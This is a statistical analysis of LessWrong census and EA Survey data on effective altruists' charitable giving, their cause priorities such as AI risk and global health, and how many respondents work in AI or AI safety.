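Another possible origin is a mistake in the 2013 results as first posted. They listed 602 of the 947 people who reported both their income and their donations as having donated nothing, which would make the median share of income donated zero. A reader pointed out that this was impossible because only 450 people in the larger group of 1,265 had donated nothing, and the post was then corrected.

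The critic's broader complaint still applies after the correction, because a median donation of $100 is small for people who identify with a movement about doing good with money, even if many were students.

### How Gwern compared the two groups

Gwern's pooled file held 2,253 people, of whom 1,599 had reported a donation.

A standard comparison of averages works badly when many people give $0 and one gives $110,000, so Gwern used a Wilcoxon rank-sum test. It ranks all the gifts from smallest to largest and checks whether one group's gifts tend to rank higher. The $110,000 gift counts only as the largest, so it would have the same effect on the result if it were $11,000,000.

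Effective altruists tended to give more than non-identifiers. If there were no difference between the groups, a gap this large would turn up in about one in 20 million samples. The difference was modest, with an estimated shift of $20 and a 95% range from roughly $0 to $50. The published test results imply that a randomly chosen effective altruist gave more than a randomly chosen non-identifier in about 58% of pairs, counting a tie as half, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

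The rank test takes no account of age or income, and Alexander's defence depended on both. Gwern therefore also ran a regression, which estimates how gifts vary with each factor while holding the others fixed. Because gifts and incomes are so skewed, both went in as natural logarithms, with $1 added first because zero has no logarithm. The fitted equation was

ln(1 + gift) = −2.06 + 1.27 × EA + 0.04 × participates + 0.094 × age + 0.32 × ln(1 + income),

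where "EA" is 1 for people who identify as effective altruists and 0 for others, and "participates" does the same for taking part in the EA community.

Adding 1.27 to a logarithm multiplies the original quantity by e^1.27, or about 3.6. For a 25-year-old who earns $33,000 and takes no part in the community, the equation predicts a gift of $37 without the effective altruist label and $134 with it. These typical gifts are far below the averages because logarithms reduce the influence of big donors.

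The age and income terms fit Alexander's account. Gifts are about 10% larger for each extra year of age, or about 2.6 times as large for ten extra years, and about a quarter larger when income doubles. Taking part in the community seems to add almost nothing beyond the effective altruist label, but that estimate is too imprecise to mean much because hardly any of these respondents took part.

The factor of 3.6 is imprecise, with a 95% range from 1.7 to 7.4. It also rests on a much smaller sample than the rank test. The regression uses only people who answered every question in it, which excluded many people from 2014 and everyone from 2013, when the census didn't ask about taking part in the community. This left 347 of the 2,253. All 347 were newcomers to the census, so the factor may not hold for long-standing members.

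Gwern also fitted a model that keeps respondents with missing answers and treats the two EA questions as signs of one underlying degree of commitment. Its coefficient was 1.77, which means predicted giving rose by a factor of about 5.9 for each unit of estimated commitment. The model already included age and income, and adding education and type of work, including whether someone was a student, moved the coefficient only to 1.81.

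### Why the factor depends on how zeros count

Several readers of *LW survey* objected to adding $1 to donations before taking the logarithm. The amount added determines how much the difference between giving nothing and giving something counts. With $1 added, going from $0 to $100 raises the logarithm by 4.6, about as much as going from $100 to $10,000. With $100 added, the first step raises it by 0.7 and the second by 3.9.

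Gwern doubted that the choice would make a material difference and noted that anyone could test it with the available data and code. A reader who did so found that adding $100 instead of $1 cut the coefficient from about 1.8 to 1.0, and adding $1,000 cut it to 0.5. These coefficients correspond to factors of about 6, 2.7 and 1.6. The coefficient was statistically significant every time, so effective altruists gave more in every version, but the estimate of how many times more depends on the amount added.

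The large factors combine two differences: effective altruists were less likely to give nothing, and those who did give gave more. Another reader suggested modelling the two separately. Gwern objected to dropping the people who gave $0, because most of them were not effective altruists and removing them would make effective altruists look worse than they were.

Gwern and a reader disagreed about what hypocrisy means. Gwern argued that by effective altruists' own standards the total matters, so a movement that raises $1 million has done better than one that raises $10,000, however many members contributed. The reader replied that if 99 of 100 effective altruists gave nothing and the last gave $1 million, the group would hardly be less hypocritical than one in which all 100 gave $100. Both are right about different questions. The total shows how much good the group may have done, but a charge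 of hypocrisy is about individuals, so the share who give nothing and the share of income given are better evidence for it.

Self-reporting could bias the comparison in either direction. People who care about appearing generous may round their gifts up, and effective altruists have more reason to care. But a reader of the charts thought effective altruists more often reported exact sums while others reported round ones. If effective altruists look up their gifts and others guess too high, the true gap is wider than reported.

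### Does the gap last into middle age?

Gwern was unsure whether the factor of 3 to 4 would hold up over a lifetime. If a 20-year-old gives $60 instead of $20 because of effective altruism, but would give $50,000 at age 50 either way, the movement has added very little to their lifetime giving. Gwern's charts offered some evidence of this pattern, with the two groups drawing closer at higher ages.

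The regression can't test whether the gap narrows with age, because it assumes that the label multiplies giving by the same factor at every age. For a 45-year-old earning $33,000, it predicts $248 without the label and $884 with it, the same ratio as at 25. A test would have to let the factor vary with age, but the sample has too few older people for that, since three-quarters of respondents were 31 or younger.

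One reader of *LW survey* divided the respondents into four age groups: under 20, 20 to 30, 30 to 40, and 40 to 70. In each group, effective altruists were less likely than others to report giving nothing, and their gifts as a whole were larger. Neither effective altruists nor others had a median of $0 at any age, which is further evidence against the critic's figure. This also counts somewhat against convergence, though the oldest group was small and covered a wide age range.

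The age pattern also comes from comparing different people at one point in time. The 45-year-olds of 2014 had reached middle age before effective altruism existed, so they are a poor guide to what its student members would do later. People who were 25 in 2014 are now in their late thirties, so a census today could test Gwern's doubt much better than the original data could, if enough of them still answer.

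In pooled data from the 2018 to 2020 EA Surveys, respondents who were twice as old gave about 54% more at the same income and number of years in the movement. Gifts also rose almost in proportion to income. These findings lend some support to Alexander's prediction that students would give more once they earned more. The survey can't test for convergence, because it has no comparison group of people outside effective altruism.

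### Pledges to give a tenth

Some effective altruists pledge to donate part of their income. In the best-known pledge, members of Giving What We Can promise at least 10% of their income to effective charities. The published results of the 2022, 2023 and 2024 LessWrong censuses include no question about pledges, so the evidence on them comes from the EA Survey.

In the surveys of 2018 to 2020, people who had ever taken the pledge gave nearly twice as much as others with similar incomes, ages and years in the movement. They also gave more than twice as large a share of their income. Rethink Priorities found a visible bump at 10% of income in the distribution of gifts for 2018, and the bump appeared again for 2019.

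Yet in the 2020 survey, excluding people who reported incomes below $5,000, fewer than half of those who had taken the pledge reported giving 10% of their income in the previous year. Some of the shortfall is due to timing, since people who signed in 2020 were reporting gifts from 2019, before the promise applied. The survey also counted anyone who had ever taken the pledge, so some may have since left it. The figure therefore underestimates the share of current members who keep their promise, but the survey has no better estimate.

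Some of the generosity attributed to the pledge may also have existed before people signed it. Signing is easier for someone who already gives 10% every year than for someone who gives 1% and would have to give much more. Controlling for income and age does not remove this difference in prior giving.

### Does the label lead to giving, or giving to the label?

The same difficulty affects every comparison between effective altruists and other people. Effective altruism may persuade people to give, but generous people may also be drawn to effective altruism, or people may decide whether to call themselves effective altruists based on what they have given.

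At least one person did the last of these. The 2013 respondent who declined the label after a year without giving added a $0 to the other group instead of to the effective altruists, which widened the gap between the groups without any change in what people gave.

Even if the label had no effect on giving, effective altruists in the 2013 data could average 2.1 times as much as everyone else. This would happen if everyone who gave nothing refused the label and it were spread at random among the 815 people who gave something. The 412 effective altruists would then average $1,813, the same as donors overall, while the other 853 people, including all the non-donors, would average about $856.

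The real ratio was 4.8 to 1, so embarrassment about giving nothing cannot explain the whole gap, even in this extreme form. Its real effect is smaller, because some effective altruists did report $0, as Alexander said he once would have. But the calculation doesn't rule out that people who already gave large amounts were more likely to call themselves effective altruists, which could explain the rest of the gap.

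The 2016 question about moral anxiety has the same problem. Among people who were not effective altruists, those who felt anxious about effective altruism gave $258 on average and those who did not gave $480. Among effective altruists, the two averages were nearly equal, at $1,842 and $1,838. Low giving may cause the anxiety, because people who agree with the ideas but give little have the most reason to feel anxious. The figures therefore don't establish the analyst's conclusion that making people anxious is a poor way to get them to donate.

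In the EA Survey, respondents who had been involved in the movement twice as long gave about 63% more than others of the same age and income. This could be because effective altruism gradually makes people more generous, or because people who give little leave the movement and stop answering the survey.

The most direct evidence comes from the 2016 LessWrong census, which asked whether effective altruism had caused respondents to make donations they otherwise wouldn't have made. Of the 1,696 people who answered, 666 (39.3%) said yes. Only 314 respondents that year took part in the EA community, so at least 352 of those who said yes were outside it.

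The question had no follow-up about amounts, so the answers don't show how much money this added. Someone who had always given $500 to a local hospital and switched it to malaria nets could truthfully say yes, because they would not otherwise have made that donation, even though their total had not changed. Someone whose first ever donation was $20 could also say yes. People are also often poor judges of what they would have done if they had never come across an idea.

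A better test would follow the same people from before they encountered effective altruism until some years after. The LessWrong census reaches some people early, since newcomers to the forum also answer it. But there is no way to link a person's answers across years, so the census cannot show whether those newcomers later gave more.

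## Which causes do respondents rank highest?

In the 2024 EA Survey, effective altruists rated AI risk and global health about equally high, with animal welfare not far behind. Ten years earlier, global poverty had been the most popular cause by a wide margin. Effective altruists who belong to LessWrong lean further towards AI than the rest. Causes are harder to rank for LessWrong respondents as a whole, because the LessWrong census questions have mostly been about which catastrophe people fear. The best substitute for a ranking is respondents' donations to named charities in 2016, when global health charities received about five times as much as the leading AI safety organisation.

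### The disasters LessWrong respondents fear

In 2016, respondents picked the disaster they thought most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100. Although LessWrong is known for its concern about AI, unfriendly AI came third. According to the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*, 355 of the 1,577 people who answered chose an engineered pandemic (22.5%), 326 nuclear war (20.6%), 271 unfriendly AI (17.2%) and 252 environmental collapse (16.0%).

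Where the next dollar or career should go depends on how likely a disaster is, but also on how much other people already spend on the problem and whether more money would help. Someone could think nuclear war the most likely disaster and still see nothing a private donor could do about it. Poverty and animal suffering can't appear in the answers because neither would wipe out humanity. Respondents also didn't have to think any of these disasters likely, and the median respondent put the chance of reaching 2100 without one at 80%.

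Donations in the same census show that respondents' priorities can differ widely from their fears. Only six people reported giving to a charity that combats nuclear risk, for a total of $491. Insect rights charities, an option the analyst had added as a joke, received more than twice as much.

The analysis also lists changes since 2014, with nuclear war up 4.8 percentage points and AI up 1.0. These figures are doubtful, because changes across all answers should add up to zero and the listed ones add up to a gain of 5.7 points. Either "other" fell by that much, or the 2014 percentages included people who skipped the question, as the 2014 percentages for effective altruism did. In the second case, the share who chose AI may not have risen.

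One question in the 2023 census came a little closer to measuring priorities. Screwtape asked whether it had been good for the world that LessWrong had become "extremely heavy" in AI alignment content over the previous three years. On a scale from 1 (no) to 10 (yes), the 452 answers averaged 6.7, and 74% were 6 or higher. Most respondents evidently approved of the attention to AI, but they weren't comparing it with any other cause.

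### Where LessWrong donors sent their money

Donations cost money, so they may show people's priorities better than their opinions do. The 2016 analysis gives the total donated to each recipient and the average gift, and dividing the total by the average gives the number of donors. In the table, MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, and CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. Existential risks are threats of human extinction or permanent collapse.

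| Recipient, 2016 | Donors | Total | Median gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation | 254 | $483,935 | $300 |
| Wikipedia | 240 | $12,766 | $20 |
| GiveDirectly (cash for poor households) | 108 | $154,410 | $450 |
| Political campaigns | 105 | $38,444 | $50 |
| MIRI | 100 | $141,793 | $100 |
| Existential risk charities other than MIRI and CFAR | 85 | $169,301 | $200 |
| Animal rights charities | 76 | $83,130 | $154 |
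| Schistosomiasis Control Initiative | 57 | $47,908 | $200 |
| Charities combating global warming | 53 | $13,012 | $100 |
| Deworm the World Initiative | 51 | $28,820 | $150 |
| CFAR | 40 | $127,101 | $150 |

Another 340 people gave $564,890 to charities not on the list, more than went to any named recipient. The figure for other existential risk charities comes from a separate question, so some of that money may also be counted under "other".

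The Against Malaria Foundation had 254 donors, two and a half times as many as MIRI, and its typical donor gave three times as much. Global health charities also had more donors than existential risk charities overall. At least 254 people gave to one of the four global health charities, while at most 185 gave to an existential risk charity. The 185 is the sum of MIRI's 100 donors and the 85 donors to other existential risk charities, so it counts anyone who gave to both twice. Some of those 85 were probably supporting work on pandemics or nuclear weapons rather than AI.

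The four global health charities received $715,073, five times MIRI's total. The ratio falls to 2.3 to 1 if the other existential risk charities are added to MIRI's total, and to 1.6 to 1 if CFAR is added too. That last ratio depends heavily on one donor, who supplied between 43% and 65% of CFAR's money, according to the method used earlier to estimate the largest gift of 2023. The equivalent range for the Against Malaria Foundation is 6% to 24%. Dollar totals can therefore reflect one person's giving, so the numbers of donors are better evidence of what respondents in general preferred.

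LessWrong's donors also look much like other effective altruists in this respect. In the 2014 EA Survey, Hurford and colleagues counted 211 donors to the Against Malaria Foundation and 77 to MIRI, a ratio of 2.7 to 1, against 2.5 to 1 on LessWrong two years later. (Many of those effective altruists had come from LessWrong, so the similarity is less surprising than it seems.)

Gifts are still an imperfect guide to priorities. The charity evaluator GiveWell had recommended the Against Malaria Foundation, GiveDirectly and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative. A donor who cared most about AI but couldn't judge the research might reasonably have followed that advice. The form also named four global health charities and only one devoted to AI.

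### The EA Survey's rankings from 2014 to 2024

In 2014, respondents to the EA Survey ticked every cause they supported. Since 2015, they have rated each cause on a five-point scale:

1. no resources
2. not a priority, but some resources
3. significant resources, but less than the top priorities
4. a near-top priority
5. the top priority

They can give the highest rating to more than one cause.

| EA Survey | Measure | Global poverty or health | AI risk | Animal welfare |
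|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | ticked as a cause they support | 71% | 41% | 36% |
| 2019 | rated 4 or 5 | 62% | 44% to 49% | 34% to 49% |
| 2024 | rated 4 or 5 | about 70% | about 70% | about 55% |

The first row is not comparable with the others, because respondents can support a cause without calling it a near-top priority. The 2019 figures come from Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, which gives ranges for most causes. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, written by Ballan for Rethink Priorities, summarises the results of the 2024 wave, which had about 1,850 respondents.

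Between 2019 and 2024, the share of respondents who rated AI risk at 4 or 5 rose by more than 20 percentage points. The share for global health did not fall over those years, so AI risk caught up by gaining support. Ratings of global health had fallen somewhat before 2019. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization*, found that respondents used to rate it even more highly than they did in 2022, when it was already roughly level with AI risk and biosecurity (the prevention of pandemics and biological attacks).

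In 2024, 35% of respondents called AI risk a top priority, 30% global health and 21% animal welfare. If the people who chose 1, 2 or 3 averaged 2.5, the average rating was about 3.9 for AI risk, slightly lower for global health and 3.5 for animal welfare. Biosecurity averaged slightly higher than animal welfare, although only 15% called it a top priority and 47% put it near the top. According to Ballan, AI risk and animal welfare are the only causes whose ratings have risen steadily since they first appeared in the survey.

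Some of the shift towards AI comes from people changing their minds. In 2019, 42% of the 1,944 people who answered said they now prioritised a different cause from the one they had favoured when they joined. Of those who had switched, 57% had moved away from global poverty, and 53% chose the long-term future when they had to pick one broad cause. These figures rely on people's recollections and leave out anyone who quit the movement because it was paying more attention to AI. If many of them left, the average rating for AI would have risen without any remaining members changing their views.

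The ranking also depends on who answers. In both 2022 and 2024, respondents who were highly engaged in effective altruism rated AI risk higher, and global health lower, than less engaged respondents did. Among the highly engaged, AI risk already had the highest average rating in 2022. If a survey reached more newcomers, global health would rank first again.

### How respondents would divide the money

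Ratings don't measure how much money respondents think a cause should get, so Rethink Priorities also asked respondents to divide the movement's resources by percentage. About 600 people took this supplementary survey between December 2023 and January 2024. On average, they allocated 29.7% to global health and development, 23.2% to AI risk, 18.7% to farmed animals, 16.0% to other existential risks, 5.1% to wild animals and 7.3% to everything else.

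The 2024 wave used broader categories. On average, respondents gave 36.6% to causes that help people in the near term, 35.0% to longtermist causes (those that aim to improve the far future, including by preventing global catastrophes), 24.3% to near-term work for animals and 10.0% to other causes. These add up to 106% because each average covers only the people who filled in that category. Highly engaged respondents gave more to longtermist causes than to near-term help for people, by 38.9% to 29.6%. Less engaged respondents favored near-term help for people by a larger margin, 45.8% to 29.7%.

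Where the next dollar should go depends on how money is currently divided as well as on the ideal division. Someone who wants AI to have 23% of the money, and believes it has 10%, should give the next dollar to AI even if they want global health to have 30%. Elsey and Moss compared the supplementary survey with an estimate of how the movement divided its resources in 2019. Respondents wanted a smaller share for global health than it was getting, and larger shares for AI and animals. On that comparison, the typical respondent would give the next dollar to AI or animals, while still wanting global health to have the largest share overall. However, the estimate was four years out of date, and spending on AI safety had grown since.

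### How rationalists differ from other effective altruists

In the fullest comparison, Rethink Charity used the 2019 wave to estimate how LessWrong members differed from non-members after controlling for characteristics such as gender, politics and membership of other groups.

LessWrong members' odds of giving AI risk top priority, as opposed to any lower rating, were 2.5 times those of non-members (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 3.4). The ratio between the percentages of members and non-members who did so is smaller. For example, if 20% of non-members gave AI top priority (an invented figure), their odds would be 1 to 4, or 0.25. Members' odds would then be 0.625, which corresponds to about 38%. Members were also about twice as likely to put global poverty in a lower category.

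When respondents had to choose a single broad cause, LessWrong members were 19.8 percentage points more likely than non-members to choose the long-term future (interval 13 to 27) and about 17 points less likely to choose global poverty (interval 9 to 26). In the whole sample, 40.8% chose the long-term future. If LessWrong members made up less than half of the sample, roughly half or more of those members must have chosen it.

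These differences may be partly due to involvement in the movement rather than anything specific to rationalists. Members of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, were also less favourable to global poverty, and people who had received career coaching from 80,000 Hours were 15 points more likely to choose the long-term future. Many people belong to several of these groups, so their effects are hard to separate, and the analysts thought this overlap probably made the odds ratios too high. All the characteristics together explained only 2% to 11% of the variation in the ratings, so whether an effective altruist reads LessWrong is a weak predictor of their individual views.

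The differences looked smaller in 2014, when Hurford and colleagues compared people by the link they had followed to the survey.

| 2014, link followed | People | Support work on poverty | Support work on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 288 | 65.6% | 45.5% |
| EA Facebook group | 165 | 75.8% | 40.0% |
| Personal contact | 121 | 71.1% | 33.9% |

Even the LessWrong group supported work on poverty more often than work on existential risk. The report is inconsistent on whether the groups differed significantly over existential risk. Chance could easily explain the 5.5-point gap between the LessWrong and Facebook groups, since two random samples of those sizes would often differ by up to about 9 points. Letting people tick as many causes as they like also hides disagreement that appears when they have to pick one. So the wider gap in 2019 doesn't prove that the groups' views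 had diverged.

The 2014 figures help show how much the survey's heavy recruitment on LessWrong mattered. Gregory Lewis, who had given feedback on the report by Hurford and colleagues, argued in the comments on it that LessWrong might be overrepresented by as much as a factor of three, which would slant the results on AI. Based on the table, cutting LessWrong's share of these 574 people to a third of its size lowers support for work on existential risk from 41.5% to 38.8% and raises support for work on poverty from 69.7% to 72.4%. Shifts this small would not change the order of the causes. But this estimate assumes that the other effective altruists who took the survey resembled those who didn't, and Lewis also worried that they might not.

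The published analyses of the 2022 and 2024 waves divide respondents by engagement and demographics instead of by LessWrong membership. AI risk has become much more popular among effective altruists since 2019, so the gap between rationalists and other respondents may well have narrowed.

### Does the winner depend on how causes are grouped?

When the 2014 results came out in 2015, readers disputed the claim that poverty was the clear leader. An essay on LessWrong had divided effective altruism into four areas: poverty, the far future, animals and "meta" work, which tries to make altruism more effective. The questionnaire had one option for poverty but three for meta work (rationality, research on prioritising causes, and charities that promote effective giving) and three for the far future (AI risk, other existential risks, and other far-future concerns).

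One commenter compared this to a survey of religions that lists Anglicans and Catholics separately but puts all Hindus in one category. An analyst could then report that Hinduism was the largest religion simply because nobody had added up the Christians. The commenter argued that an analyst who groups causes into four areas has to assign every option to one of them before saying which area ranks highest.

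Hurford and colleagues had in fact published both versions, and a third is easy to work out from their figures.

| Way of counting, 2014 | Meta | Poverty | Far future | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular single option | 422 | 579 | 332 | 296 |
| People who ticked at least one option | 616 | 579 | 441 | 296 |
| Total ticks | 1,178 | 579 | 866 | 296 |

Poverty ranks first, second or third depending on how answers are counted. Total ticks are the least informative measure, because an area gets more ticks by having more boxes on the form. Counting each person once per area avoids most of this problem, though an area with three boxes still has three chances to be ticked.

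Another reader questioned the grouping itself, doubting that rationality belongs under meta work as plainly as Catholicism belongs under Christianity. The commenter who had made the comparison conceded this, but replied that all these activities aim to produce more altruists, more capable ones or better projects. The other reader thought this only showed that "meta" was an unusually broad category.

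The full wording of the rationality option, "Improving rationality or science", adds to the problem because it combines two causes. One reader strongly favoured improving science, for example through open data, but was indifferent to rationality workshops. Hurford agreed that combining the two had been a mistake. It could have changed which cause ranked first, because meta work led poverty by only 37 people. If at least 38 of the 616 ticked this option and neither of the other two meta options, leaving it out would return poverty to first place.

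Another reader thought the differences in support were exaggerated. Poverty had less than twice as many supporters as animals, the smallest of the four areas, which this reader considered a roughly even split. Nobody had thought the areas were exactly equal in popularity, and a significance test had shown only that they were not.

Later waves have the same problem. In 2019, global poverty was the most popular single cause, but when respondents had to choose one broad area, more chose the long-term future than any other. Of those who had called climate change a top priority, 46% chose the long-term future, so counting climate change as a near-term cause would have misclassified almost half of them. In the supplementary survey of 2023–24, global health received the largest share of resources of any single cause, at 29.7%, but AI and other existential risks together received 39.2%.

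In 2022, 63.6% of respondents gave their highest rating to a longtermist cause, 46.8% gave it to a neartermist cause, and 26% gave it to at least one of each. The longtermist group contained five causes and the neartermist group three, so the longtermist group had more chances to include a respondent's favourite.

Even so, the shift towards the far future since 2014 is too large to come from grouping alone. When Hurford and colleagues counted people in 2014, the far future trailed poverty by 441 to 579, even though it covered three options and poverty only one. By 2022 the longtermist group led by nearly 17 points, though its advantage in the number of options was smaller. Grouping doesn't affect the comparison of AI between 2019 and 2024, which uses a single cause rated on a single scale.

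### Do LessWrong respondents consider themselves longtermists?

Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the very long-term future matter most morally, or at least matter a great deal. In the 2023 LessWrong census, 461 people rated how strongly they identified as "Longtermist" on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.0, the middle of the scale, and the average for "Effective Altruist" was the same. About 43% chose 5 or higher, including 16% who chose 6 or 7, and 35% chose 3 or lower.

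A respondent's rating on "Longtermist" is weak evidence of how highly they prioritize AI safety. People who expect dangerous AI within their own lifetimes have reason to work on it even if they care only about those alive today. In the same census, the median forecast among LessWrong respondents was that AI would do the intellectual work of human experts by 2030. A committed longtermist, meanwhile, might put pandemics or nuclear war ahead of AI.

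Effective altruists are divided about longtermism too. In 2022, Elsey and Moss found that 46% agreed that the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, while 37% disagreed. People who agreed tended to rate AI risk more highly. But between 2022 and 2024, the average rating for AI risk rose while agreement with longtermism hardly changed and, if anything, fell slightly.

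## How many respondents work in AI safety or plan to?

The published results don't include the number of rationalists who work in AI safety, so it has to be estimated from answers to other questions. About 15% of recent LessWrong respondents work or study in some area of AI, and about a quarter consider themselves members of the AI alignment community. The share with a paid job in AI safety is probably lower than either. The evidence about career plans is weaker still, because the published figures don't separate AI from other causes.

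### Respondents who work or study in AI

AI has been a separate field in the LessWrong results since at least 2011, and the option has been called "Computers (AI)" since 2012. About 3% or 4% of respondents were in AI in each census up to 2016. The share was 18.0% in Screwtape's first census and has been between 15% and 16% since.

| Census | AI as field | Non-profit work | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
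| 2011 | 43 (3.9%) | 34 (3.1%) | 470 (43.1%) |
| 2012 | 39 (3.3%) | 44 (3.7%) | 476 (40.2%) |
| 2013 | 47 (2.9%) | 46 (2.8%) | 661 (40.4%) |
| 2014 | 42 (2.8%) | 58 (3.9%) | 553 (36.8%) |
| 2016 | 79 (3.5%) | 152 (about 6.5%) | 968 (about 41%) |
| 2022 | 32 (18.0%) | 22 (12.0%) | 37 (20.2%) |
| 2023 | 82 (15.6%) | 36 (6.6%) | 143 (26.1%) |
| 2024 | 41 (15.4%) | 27 (9.8%) | 52 (18.9%) |

The percentages for 2011 to 2014 include the few people who skipped the question. This makes almost no difference in those years, but a large one in 2016. Only about 2,350 people answered the neighbouring questions that year, yet the answers on employment add up to 3,040, so respondents could evidently choose more than one. The 2016 analyst divided by all 3,083 respondents and reported that the share of students had fallen by 5.4 points since 2014. Among people who answered the question, it probably didn't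 fall at all. The share dropped later, and by 2024 fewer than one respondent in five was a student.

The AI share jumped between the spring of 2016 and early 2023, a period with no usable censuses. OpenAI released ChatGPT only two months before the "2022" census opened, and few people can change fields in two months, so most of the increase must have come before the chatbot boom. The share shows no sign of a further rise since then. The difference between 18.0% and 15.6% could easily be due to chance in samples of this size.

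Part of the jump may have occurred because people outside AI stopped answering. The number of respondents in AI was almost the same in 2023 as in 2016 (82 and 79), while the number in all other fields combined fell by about four-fifths, from roughly 2,150 to 444. LessWrong had filled up with posts about AI between the two surveys, and readers with no professional interest in the subject may have left. But this can't explain the whole jump, because the number in AI nearly doubled from 42 in *2014 Survey Results* to 82 in 2023, even though the 2023 census was little more than a third the size. At least 40 of the 82 had therefore entered the field after 2014, joined the forum after 2014, or missed that year's census.

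The rise in AI work does not necessarily mean a rise in AI safety work. Technology companies hired many machine learning engineers over the same years, and programmers were already the largest group on LessWrong. A programmer who switched from building websites to building chatbots would have raised the AI share without doing any safety work.

If students were as common among respondents in AI as among all respondents, about 21 of the 82 people in AI in 2023 and about 8 of the 41 in 2024 were students. That would leave roughly 61 people in 2023 and 33 in 2024, including some between jobs, split between AI safety and all other AI work.

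The "Computers (AI)" count is therefore only a rough upper limit for technical safety work. The 2024 form told people with more than one field to choose the most important, so someone who works on the mathematics of alignment could reasonably have chosen "Mathematics". Policy staff would mostly be under law, economics or "other", and an office manager at a safety institute might choose "Business". These people all have AI safety careers as this report defines them, but none of them would be among the 41.

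### Is non-profit work a better guide?

The share of respondents in non-profit work could serve as a second measure, because many AI safety organisations are charities, but its rise from 6.6% in 2023 to 9.8% in 2024 was not statistically significant. By the test applied earlier to the effective altruism figures, a difference between samples of 548 and 275 people would have to exceed 4.1 points to be significant, and this one was 3.2 points. In 2024, 27 of the 275 respondents worked for non-profits, nine more than the 18 expected at the 2023 rate.

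The share had fallen the year before, from 12.0% in *2022 Survey Results* to 6.6%, a slightly larger drop than chance would usually produce. Non-profits are unlikely to have lost half their rationalist staff in a year and then regained many of them. The drop may instead reflect the 2022 sample, which was small and leaned towards committed users of the site. Such users may be more likely to work for organisations connected with the community.

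The longer trend is also hard to interpret. About 6.5% of the people who answered in 2016 did some non-profit work, almost the same as in 2023, although the 2016 form also let people tick it as a second occupation. Over the same period, the AI share more than quadrupled. If most of the new AI respondents had joined charities, the non-profit share should have risen sharply too, so most of them probably work for companies or study.

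### The closest questions to a direct one

Alexander's Astral Codex Ten posts on his 2024 and 2025 surveys give no figures for readers' jobs, though the 2025 post discusses selected answers on subjects ranging from architecture to shoplifting. Any count of his rationalist readers' occupations would have to come from the data files.

The remaining evidence comes from questions that cover AI safety along with other things, or that measure belonging or agreement instead of work.

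| Survey | Question | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong 2024 | member of the "AI Alignment" community | 260 | 23.8% yes, 28.8% sorta |
| LessWrong 2024 | why they aren't working on their field's most important problem | not given | around 45% wrote "I am" |
| LessWrong 2024 | ever found a job or an employee through the community | 268 | 12.7% yes, 6.3% maybe |
| EA Survey 2024 | main way of doing good is full-time work on an impactful cause | up to 2,078 | 28.7% |
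| EA Survey 2024 | main way of doing good is building skills for later | up to 2,078 | 26% |
| LessWrong 2014 | agreement with MIRI's mission, from 1 to 5 | 1,412 | average 3.9, median 4 |

**Current work.** The published summary of the LessWrong question about the most important problem in one's field doesn't show how many of the people who named AI alignment were working on it. Screwtape saw many answers about alignment, and 45% wrote "I am" to say they were working on the problem they named, far more than Screwtape had expected. But that figure covers every field, so it could include a doctor trying to cure malaria as well as an alignment researcher, and the summary doesn't pair the two answers.

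The question about jobs has a similar limitation because it covers work in any field. In the 2024 survey, 34 people said they had found a job or an employee through the LessWrong community, 12 of them repeatedly. AI safety organisations probably account for some of these, but a start-up founder who hired a programmer at a meetup would also say yes.

The EA Survey gives a better idea of how many people work directly on a cause, but its published career figures aren't broken down by cause. In early 2024, effective altruists wanted 23.2% of the movement's resources to go to AI risk, and later that year 35% called it a top priority. As a rough estimate, if 23.2% of full-time workers worked on AI risk, they would make up about 7% of all respondents, and if 35% did, they would make up 10%. The real figure could easily lie outside this range, since people can't always find a job in the cause they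 prefer.

Accounting for engagement raises the estimate. Among highly engaged effective altruists, 42.4% said full-time work on a cause was their main way of doing good, compared with 11.7% of less engaged ones. Highly engaged people also rate AI risk higher, so people who work full time on a cause probably favour AI more than respondents in general do.

The same calculation puts the share of effective altruists preparing for a career in AI safety at 6% to 9%, based on the 26% who were mainly building skills for later. This is weaker evidence, because a student who is building skills may not have settled on a cause. When the 2024 survey asked respondents for their main career strategy, research was the most common choice at 18.5%, and 14% were still deciding, down from 19.6% in 2022. Among highly engaged respondents, 12.8% chose government and policy, compared with 7.2% of the rest. Any of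 these strategies could lead to a job in AI safety or in another cause, such as animal welfare.

The share earning to give rose from 10.2% in 2022 to 15% in 2024. Someone who works at a bank and donates everything they can to alignment research may be doing a lot for AI safety, but doesn't have an AI safety career as defined here.

In 2014, at least half of the 1,412 LessWrong respondents who rated the mission of MIRI, the community's best-known AI safety organisation, gave it 4 or 5 out of 5. That is at least 706 people, while only 42 respondents worked or studied in AI, including any whose work was unrelated to safety. Supporters of MIRI's mission therefore outnumbered people in AI by at least 16 to 1. Respondents were less sure that MIRI was effective, rating it 3.2 on average.

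The 2024 career figures have not been published separately for the rationalist subgroup. In the 2019 EA Survey, LessWrong members were much more likely than other effective altruists to give AI top priority, so a larger share of them probably work on it or hope to.

### AI safety as a community

More LessWrong respondents say they belong to the AI alignment community than say they work or study in AI. In 2024, 62 people answered yes to "AI Alignment" and another 75 answered "sorta". Of the other communities listed, only effective altruism (69), LessWrong itself and Alexander's blog got more yeses.

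At least 21 of the 62 who said yes did not give AI as their field, since only 41 people did. Some of them may be mathematicians, lawyers or administrators who work on AI safety under another heading. Others probably read alignment papers in their spare time but work on something else. Many of the 41 may also not consider themselves part of the alignment community. The published totals are consistent with any overlap between the two groups, from none to all 41. Someone with the public data file could count the overlap among respondents who agreed to share their answers, which would be the best available estimate of technical safety work on LessWrong, though it would still include students.

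The "AI safety" write-ins in 2023 surprised Screwtape, who thought of AI safety as a field of work. On reflection, Screwtape decided that a field this small probably does function as a community.

Five respondents to the same census named AI safety as the most important community in their lives. Church and tabletop gaming groups also had five each. Family was the most common answer, with 40 people, followed by the rationalist community with 33, unspecified friends with 22 and effective altruism with 16. Four people named their work in general.

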